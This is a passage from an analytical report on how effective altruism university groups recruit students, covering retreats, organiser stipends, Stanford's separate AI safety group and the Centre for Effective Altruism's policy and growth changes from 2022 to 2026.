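Banerjee later ran a retreat himself, for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania who were all taking the introductory fellowship or had just finished it. He thought the social side went well, but he felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously, even though he knew that conversion wasn't supposed to be the goal. The retreat is some evidence against his theory, since going away together doesn't seem to have disabled anyone's judgement. The most likely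 explanation is that his guests were all beginners, whereas in California he was surrounded by people who had already made up their minds. If so, who attends matters more than the setting, and the mix of newcomers and committed members that Trevor Levin had recommended is riskier than a group of beginners.

McCurdy apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's own summits, and agreed that retreats can go very well or very badly. But she defended them for much the same reasons as Levin had. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she didn't regret going. She rejected the claim that retreats work mainly by disabling judgement, though she strongly advised people to have another community to go back to that would argue with them.

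A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was more critical. Those workshops deliberately used the same intensity to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter considered this risky, and had been impressed that the staff taught only ways of thinking and never pushed a conclusion, although many of them were convinced that humanity was in danger. The commenter became much less willing to support university recruitment in its existing form after hearing that student retreats used the same atmosphere to promote one cause. McCurdy and this commenter both thought that retreats make people readier to change. That readiness is useful when people then hear several sides of a question, but a retreat that presents only one side for five days makes it dangerous.

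The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) went on running retreats for organisers. In *About this retreat*, which invited applications in late 2023, CEA told organisers that most attendees rate such retreats as 3 to 30 times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Banerjee might well have given a high rating too on his way home from California, since his doubts took months to develop. Asking attendees again a year later would be a better test. Levin withdrew his support for *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, partly because of Banerjee's post, and added a note to it in which he wrote that groups should mostly offer good places on campus to work and talk.

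### Paying organisers

Banerjee described his pay as "an outrageous amount of money" without giving the figure. He pointed out that other students run clubs without pay, and that most EA organisers he knew of came from wealthy families, so the money didn't free them from other jobs. The pay hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He wanted to limit payment to students who needed it, cut it to something like $15 an hour, or drop it if a survey of organisers showed that it had achieved little.

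Another organiser reported the reverse. Before the funding, organising had felt like a distraction from more important things. Afterwards the organiser put in at least twice the hours and felt more responsible for the group. McCurdy had held part-time jobs at college and was grateful to be paid to run her group instead, though she gave up the money in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. She was sympathetic to paying organisers according to need but said need was hard to track.

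Both experiences are believable, so pay probably leads some students to do more work but not others. Another commenter raised a worry that applies to both groups. If organisers expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general, they will tend to promote AI safety, and people who spend months arguing for a view often come to hold it. Paying only students who need the money would waste less but wouldn't solve this problem, and it might make it worse, because a student who depends on the income has more to lose by disagreeing with the funder.

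### Stanford's separate AI group

MacAskill's main proposal was to give AI safety its own movement, since it was now large enough to stand alone. He feared that it would otherwise "end up eating EA" and leave too little room for asking how to do the most good. The former workshop worker disagreed, arguing that people who reach AI safety through EA's principles belong in EA. Another commenter thought a split would leave each side with less variety of opinion. A month later, Barnes (2023) still treated the question as open in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*.

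The organisers of Stanford's EA group had already set up a separate group for AI in spring 2022. Some members had felt that Stanford EA was only about AI, and talks on the subject were drawing students whom the EA group had never reached. Gabriel Mukobi published the new group's plan that summer as *The Tree of Life*. He had once worried mainly about farm animals and found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but the field's rapid progress in 2022 made him take the warnings seriously.

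The *Washington Post* made him the main example in a July 2023 story about AI safety on campus, which the *Anchorage Daily News* reprinted. The *Post* reported that he planned to "funnel" the most promising students into a pipeline and to avoid "unaligned AI professors", and that his September 2022 email to Stanford's mailing lists mentioned neither EA nor longtermism. The quotations are accurate, but his own post adds a good deal to them.

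Mukobi drew the plan as a tree. The soil is a wide pool of students, whom the group reaches through mass emails and short announcements in lectures. The roots are the funnel, a reading group on AI safety. The trunk is training, mentoring and weekly working sessions for "Core Members", and the branches are jobs and professional contacts. He expected many students to leave during the reading group, mostly because they would realise they didn't want to work on AI safety, and he didn't want to force them into careers that wouldn't suit them. But the organisers would also judge who seemed promising, and only those students would become Core Members.

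The planned first meeting was more one-sided. Mukobi wrote of having an audience "captive with free food and books for an hour". Attendees would watch a roughly 20-minute introduction to the dangers of AI, discuss some prompts and sign up for the reading group. He didn't mention including anyone who disagreed.

He seems to have used "unaligned" to describe professors who thought the subject was not worth working on. He still intended to ask for a few minutes at the start of lectures, and the policy was to last only until the group had a better reputation. The *Post* left out both limits. The policy is still strange for a university club, because those professors are among the people best placed to tell students what might be wrong with the argument.

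He left EA out on purpose, arguing that working on AI safety doesn't require an EA outlook and that EA puts some suitable students off. His email was open about the cause and warned of human extinction. It also offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction, but he didn't mention where the group had come from. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Gabriel Mukobi*, lists him as co-president of both groups, so anyone who looked could have found the connection. A first-year reading about a seminar for course credit probably wouldn't look, and he could have disclosed it in one sentence of the email.

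Critics quoted in the *Post* had wider concerns. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, said that fear of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. An Open Philanthropy spokesman answered that those harms deserve a strong response and share a root cause with the larger risks, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on human extinction, had a concern closer to Banerjee's. He thought students were learning from online forums where authors correct each other's posts and academic experts play no part. Steve Luby, who taught the course with him, found the arguments about AI more persuasive, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried.

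When the reporter told Mukobi that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concerns. The *Post* doesn't report a fuller answer. By then about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses, and Mukobi had noted on his plan that the first year had diverged significantly from it. The plan is therefore better evidence of what he intended in 2022 than of how the group treated people.

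### Whether a separate group answers Banerjee

According to one commenter, Banerjee's complaint was about groups that claim to help students find their own answers but steer them towards approved ones. A separate AI group largely avoids this problem. Stanford AI Alignment says its mission is to accelerate students into AI safety careers, so students who join shouldn't expect it to be neutral between malaria and AI. Moving the AI events there also lets the EA group make room for other causes.

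The rest of his complaint still applies after the move to AI safety. Mukobi planned invitation-only retreats for Core Members. He would measure success mainly by how many students took up AI safety careers because of the group, the kind of count MacAskill had warned about. To balance it, he would look at students' skills, the sense of community and the group's reputation, but not at whether students understood the objections. The EA group would also refer any students in its introductory fellowship who showed an interest in AI, much as Banerjee had done with two of his five. Open Philanthropy's fellowship pays organisers of AI safety groups too.

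A separate AI safety group can also displace the EA group, which MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed is often happening on campuses. Students then know what they are joining, but an AI safety reading group doesn't show them several causes before they choose one, as the EA fellowship does. The two students in Banerjee's cohort who chose global health might never have joined such a group.

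## What the Centre for Effective Altruism changed, 2022 to 2026

CEA's advice and programmes moved some way towards what Hawking and Banerjee wanted, but CEA usually explained the changes in terms of money or staff time and seldom mentioned critics. Money became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been one of the movement's biggest donors. The collapse came between "Bad Omens" and Banerjee's post, so a change that followed either post may have been caused more by the collapse than by the critics.

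In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ended its special support for groups at leading universities. In *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, it explained the decision by citing a survey in which organisers rated its help as about 85 per cent as valuable as the average service they received from other organisations. CEA called its support "good but not excellent".

### Advice to organisers

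In November 2022, six months after Hawking's post, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published a strategy for its university team in which it called for "epistemically robust" groups. CEA argued that student groups shape the culture of the whole movement because so many new members come from universities. It also wanted students who never join, but who may be influential one day, to come away with an accurate idea of EA. Both points fit Hawking's criticism, though CEA didn't mention him. In the same strategy, CEA hoped somebody would create ways for promising members to deepen their involvement "quickly", although Hawking had worried about that kind of haste.

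Jessica McCurdy, who led the team, illustrated the danger in a talk at an EA Global conference in early 2023. In her example, Skeptical Serena asks whether anyone can predict an action's long-run consequences and, if not, whether randomised trials are any use. Zealous Zack tells her it's a good point, but that even 20-year studies show the programmes working. She starts to object that nobody can measure every effect, but Zack has turned to someone else because he wants to talk to as many people as possible. Serena loses interest, and the group fills with people like Agreeable Allen and Easily Persuadable Ellie.

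Serena closely resembles Hawking's Alice, but McCurdy may have noticed the problem independently, since she said she was drawing on anecdotes from almost seven years around university groups. She also warned against being too open. Overly Open Otis lets a member spend the group's time on a problem because it has affected them personally, which McCurdy thought wasted scarce hours and misrepresented a movement that compares problems impartially. Exclusionary Enid mistakenly brushes off someone who wants to prevent wars between great powers, on the grounds that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone.

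A student organiser who tries not to act like Otis may end up acting like Enid. But McCurdy's advice on whom to encourage is better than what Banerjee did with his five students. She told organisers to look for newcomers who engage seriously with the ideas, and not to push them towards particular views. When she later published the talk, she added that she had probably become too worried about these risks, and that it had been a mistake to sound less enthusiastic about recruitment.

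CEA rewrote its Groups Resource Centre, an online handbook for organisers, in October 2023. *Launching the new EA Groups Resource Centre* (Robinson, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the changes were based on more than forty interviews with users. The new version separated guidance on career conversations from guidance on other one-to-one talks, and added a guide to what a group might do after an introductory fellowship. An older guidance page, *One on ones*, had told organisers they should be able to answer common questions with ease, and had recommended an Oxford guide that covered "finding leads", a sales term.

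The Centre for Effective Altruism's handbook now includes pages titled "Activities to be cautious about" and "Tips on talking about money in EA groups". In April 2026, the Centre reminded organisers of its material on codes of conduct, inclusion and appointing a contact person in *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*. It explained that organisers regularly said they cared about these topics.

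### Whom CEA supports

Organisers can ignore a handbook, but CEA also decides whom to mentor and fund. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) reported that most applicants rejected from UGAP, the programme for new groups, were not yet able, or not comfortable enough, to talk about complicated EA ideas. McCurdy had told Banerjee much the same a month earlier. UGAP received 85 applications that autumn and had 43 participants. The team had raised its standard, citing the fall in funding.

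A group that wants a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now needs at least one organiser who has passed a 20- to 25-minute interview. According to CEA's *Group Support Grants*, the questions cover knowledge of EA and "organising intuitions", and about three quarters of active lead organisers pass. That is enough time to learn how an organiser would answer a student like Serena. But because only one organiser has to pass, the people who lead most of a group's discussions may never have spoken to CEA. Groups that don't seek a grant don't need to do the interview.

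CEA had too few staff to supervise the groups closely. Its university team had three members in September 2023 and the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff in late 2024, a year in which it mentored 189 organisers.

### Organiser pay

In late 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged UGAP with its Organiser Support Programme (OSP) to reduce overhead, and stopped guaranteeing stipends to the organisers of new groups. In its October 2024 review, CEA wrote that it believed the money could have more impact elsewhere. The review didn't mention Banerjee, who had criticised organisers' pay a few months before the merger. CEA had also considered paying according to need, one of the options Banerjee suggested, but wasn't sure it was practical.

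The saving was small. In autumn 2023, 36 organisers received the stipend of $1,500 a semester for five to seven hours' work a week, a total of $54,000. Open Philanthropy had awarded $3.1 million in a single round a year earlier, and it kept accepting applications from student organisers until the end of 2024.

When Open Philanthropy stopped the payments, it gave students' opinions of them as a reason. Rose (2024) explained in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organisers it funded. On average, they said the money made them more motivated, more effective and likely to work more hours, and some could not have organised without it. But they also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the money, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention it.

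Rose found the decision difficult. He wanted organisers to spend their "weirdness points" on EA's unconventional ideas instead of on defending their pay. He cited an earlier post by George Rosenfeld, who had found that many of his first conversations about EA turned into arguments about the movement's spending. This is the clearest case of criticism affecting one of these decisions, although the funder made it, not CEA, and Rosenfeld had since joined the funder's staff.

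Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation close to the movement, objected in the comments. He thought a club that teaches cost-effectiveness would now have to tell students that paying organisers made sense, but that the funder had stopped because people found it weird. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't compromised its principles if it believed the change did more good overall, taking reputation into account. Someone also replied that paid organisers might do more work, but not enough to justify the cost, and that paying them weakens a group's appeal to altruism. These replies seem right, because an organiser's main job is to attract other people, and those people's opinion of the pay affects how much good the money does.

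Poorer students may have lost the most. When the Centre for Effective Altruism explained the new arrangements, someone who ran a group alone commented that an Open Philanthropy grant had done the most to make this possible, and feared that only well-off students would now be able to lead groups. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56 per cent of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. A third suspected that few organisers had applied because they needed the money. CEA replied that it would look into how many had needed it.

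CEA took over the funding of EA groups from Open Philanthropy, including the pay of two full-time organisers. It said it would explore paying part-time organisers and hoped to publish its thinking by the summer of 2025, but its group grants still exclude stipends and salaries. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, closed its programme for student groups on 22 July 2025, according to its *University Group Funding*. An undergraduate who runs an EA group part-time therefore can't get paid through either scheme, though other funders may help.

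CEA also spends less on the groups' expenses than it used to. It gave 91 groups a total of $329,809 in the 2022–23 academic year. In 2023–24 it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, which was 63 per cent less. A larger group can now expect $4,500 to $9,000 a year, mostly for things like snacks, books and rooms.

### Retreats

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held a three-day retreat for 37 organisers in January 2024, but decided late that year not to hold another the following winter. It still considered these retreats "relatively valuable", but thought it could help organisers run better groups by spending the time on mentoring, grants and hiring. It was considering a summer retreat instead, because one it had tried in August 2024 had gone well. CEA said nothing about Banerjee's claim that retreats weaken people's judgement.

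CEA is more reluctant to fund student retreats than other activities, because they cost more and are often harder to organise. It pays up to $150 a person for two nights, and for no more than one retreat a semester. At $150 a person, the West Coast retreat would have received about $6,450 for its 43 attendees, roughly half of what CEA paid. Harvard's group would have needed 67 attendees to cover two nights at Essex Woods, excluding food. This spending cap addresses the complaint about extravagance, but a cheaper retreat can be just as one-sided.

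### AI safety groups and careers advice

In August 2024, a year after MacAskill had suggested giving AI safety its own movement, CEA handed its work with AI safety groups to a new organisation called Kairos. CEA had begun helping such groups because they asked for help. In February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to run the work, and he left with Kairos's other co-founder, Neav Topaz, to continue it independently. CEA didn't cite MacAskill when it explained the change. It said it wanted to stay "principles-first", which means supporting groups that teach general ideas such as impartiality and weighing trade-offs and aren't attached to one cause.

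In 2025 Open Philanthropy passed its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, because it thought organisers benefited from more active support than it could provide. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes a single programme of funding and mentorship for these organisers.

The separation is less complete on campus. CEA won't give a grant to an AI safety group, but it will pay for an AI safety fellowship inside an EA group. A student who joins to compare causes may still find that most activities after the introductory course are about AI, as Zazie Huml did at Harvard.

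It also became harder to find careers advice that covered every cause. After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in 2025, organisers asked when they should still send students there. The Centre for Effective Altruism answered that students whose plans might not focus enough on AI could apply for advice, but organisers should warn them they were more likely to be turned down. The Centre listed alternatives, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It saw no need to take 80,000 Hours articles off the fellowship syllabuses, but suggested recommending particular pages instead of the whole website.

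### The return to growth

By late 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) no longer thought overzealous organisers were the main danger. In a footnote to its plans for ten leading universities, it acknowledged past cases but wrote that "we are just pretty far from that world right now". It still wanted groups to emphasise critical thinking and humility.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made growth the "cornerstone" of its strategy for 2025 and 2026, after choosing not to pursue it in 2024. Zachary Robinson, its chief executive, wrote that effective altruism had been in a "defensive crouch" since FTX collapsed. He wanted more people to use their careers and donations to do good. He also argued that growth would show funders and the wider world that the movement had recovered. This gives CEA a reason to want higher numbers whether or not each new member benefits.

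Robinson promised that this would not be "growth at all costs". He warned that growth could attract bad actors, damage the movement's culture or epistemics, and give newcomers a bad experience, and he was wary of Goodhart's law. CEA later told its staff to put real impact ahead of numerical targets. It also tracks quality, for example by asking event attendees what useful actions they have taken, and says it won't dilute EA's ideas to raise participation.

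Li and colleagues reported the results in February 2026. CEA had aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 per cent in 2025 and achieved 20 to 25 per cent "across every tier" of engagement. These tiers record what people do, not how well they understand EA:

- **Exploring EA** (58,000 people in 2025) includes anyone who viewed three pages of the movement's main website or clicked a link in its newsletter.
- **Actively involved** (10,000) includes people who finished an introductory fellowship or attended a regional conference.
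- **Committing to impact** (4,900) consists mainly of people who attended EA Global, plus highly engaged members of groups.
- **Actualising impact** (about 2,700) covers people who had taken part in CEA's programmes in the previous three years and who, according to LinkedIn, held a job that CEA considers high-impact. CEA doesn't claim to have caused their career choices.

Student groups account for little of this. The groups that CEA supports had about 360 highly engaged members in 2025, or 7 per cent of the people in the "committing" tier. The overall growth rate is therefore a poor guide to what happened on campuses, where some figures rose much faster.

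| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot universities** | | | |
| Attended an introductory event | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| **Other supported groups** | | | |
| Attended an introductory event | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Finished an introductory fellowship | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
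| Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

CEA reported larger percentages in some of these rows, such as 233 per cent for the rise from 36 to 84, apparently because it calculated the ratio of the two years instead of the increase. It also supported more groups in 2025, so the average group grew by less than the table suggests.

CEA was still counting highly engaged EAs nearly four years after Hawking advised organisers to stop thinking about producing them. It had more safeguards than in 2022, but it published no figure for newcomers who had a bad experience, a risk it had itself identified. Asking attendees what they have done since an event won't reveal much about students who walked out of their second fellowship session. CEA aimed to grow by 10 to 15 per cent in 2026, less than in 2025, so that it could improve its programmes before trying to grow faster.

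### Toronto and Penn

*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, quotes Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group. She said that CEA had given the group "a bunch of grant money" and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y". The group's stated aim was only to introduce students to EA, but Lin thought it was hard to do that without also telling them they ought to choose their careers accordingly. She found the ideas interesting, but quit because she "didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

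In most of the earlier criticism, newcomers feel used. Lin felt used as a recruiter, and better treatment of newcomers wouldn't necessarily have helped her. The magazine doesn't give the dates of her term, but she probably served between 2021, when CEA started its mentoring programme for new groups, and December 2025, when the University of Toronto (2025) updated a listing that names a different president. Her mentors may have been working before or after most of CEA's changes.

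Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's group, was happier with the role. He said that leading a club multiplies his impact, because he can convince others to go into AI safety or give away 10 per cent of their income, instead of only doing so himself. He also hoped the club would be "a place for us to have fun". When he asked for advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone welcomed the group as a "force multiplier" that would produce "value-aligned, high-agency kids". A student who read that could easily feel treated as a means to an end.

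Hassan, a student, makes much the same calculation that CEA once made for its campus specialists, and it gives an organiser the same reason to prefer people who are easy to convince. But the article contains no complaint about how he treats members. At the first meeting he talked about global health, although he was considering a career in AI safety. He told the audience that training one guide dog cost about $40,000 in 2013, enough for 2,000 operations at $20 each to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease.

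When he arrived at Penn, he found the group's Slack workspace empty. The magazine reported that by 2024 all the former organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Yet CEA had listed Penn among its ten pilot groups in October 2024. A group can apparently collapse when a few students leave, even if it receives extra mentoring.

Toronto's group is also looking for new organisers. In *Build a flourishing EA group at the University of Toronto*, Kostousov and Wan (2026) wrote that the group ran only introductory fellowships and that they wanted to add regular socials, retreats, career talks and more marketing. A member of CEA's groups team replied two days later and offered to connect them with its support programme.
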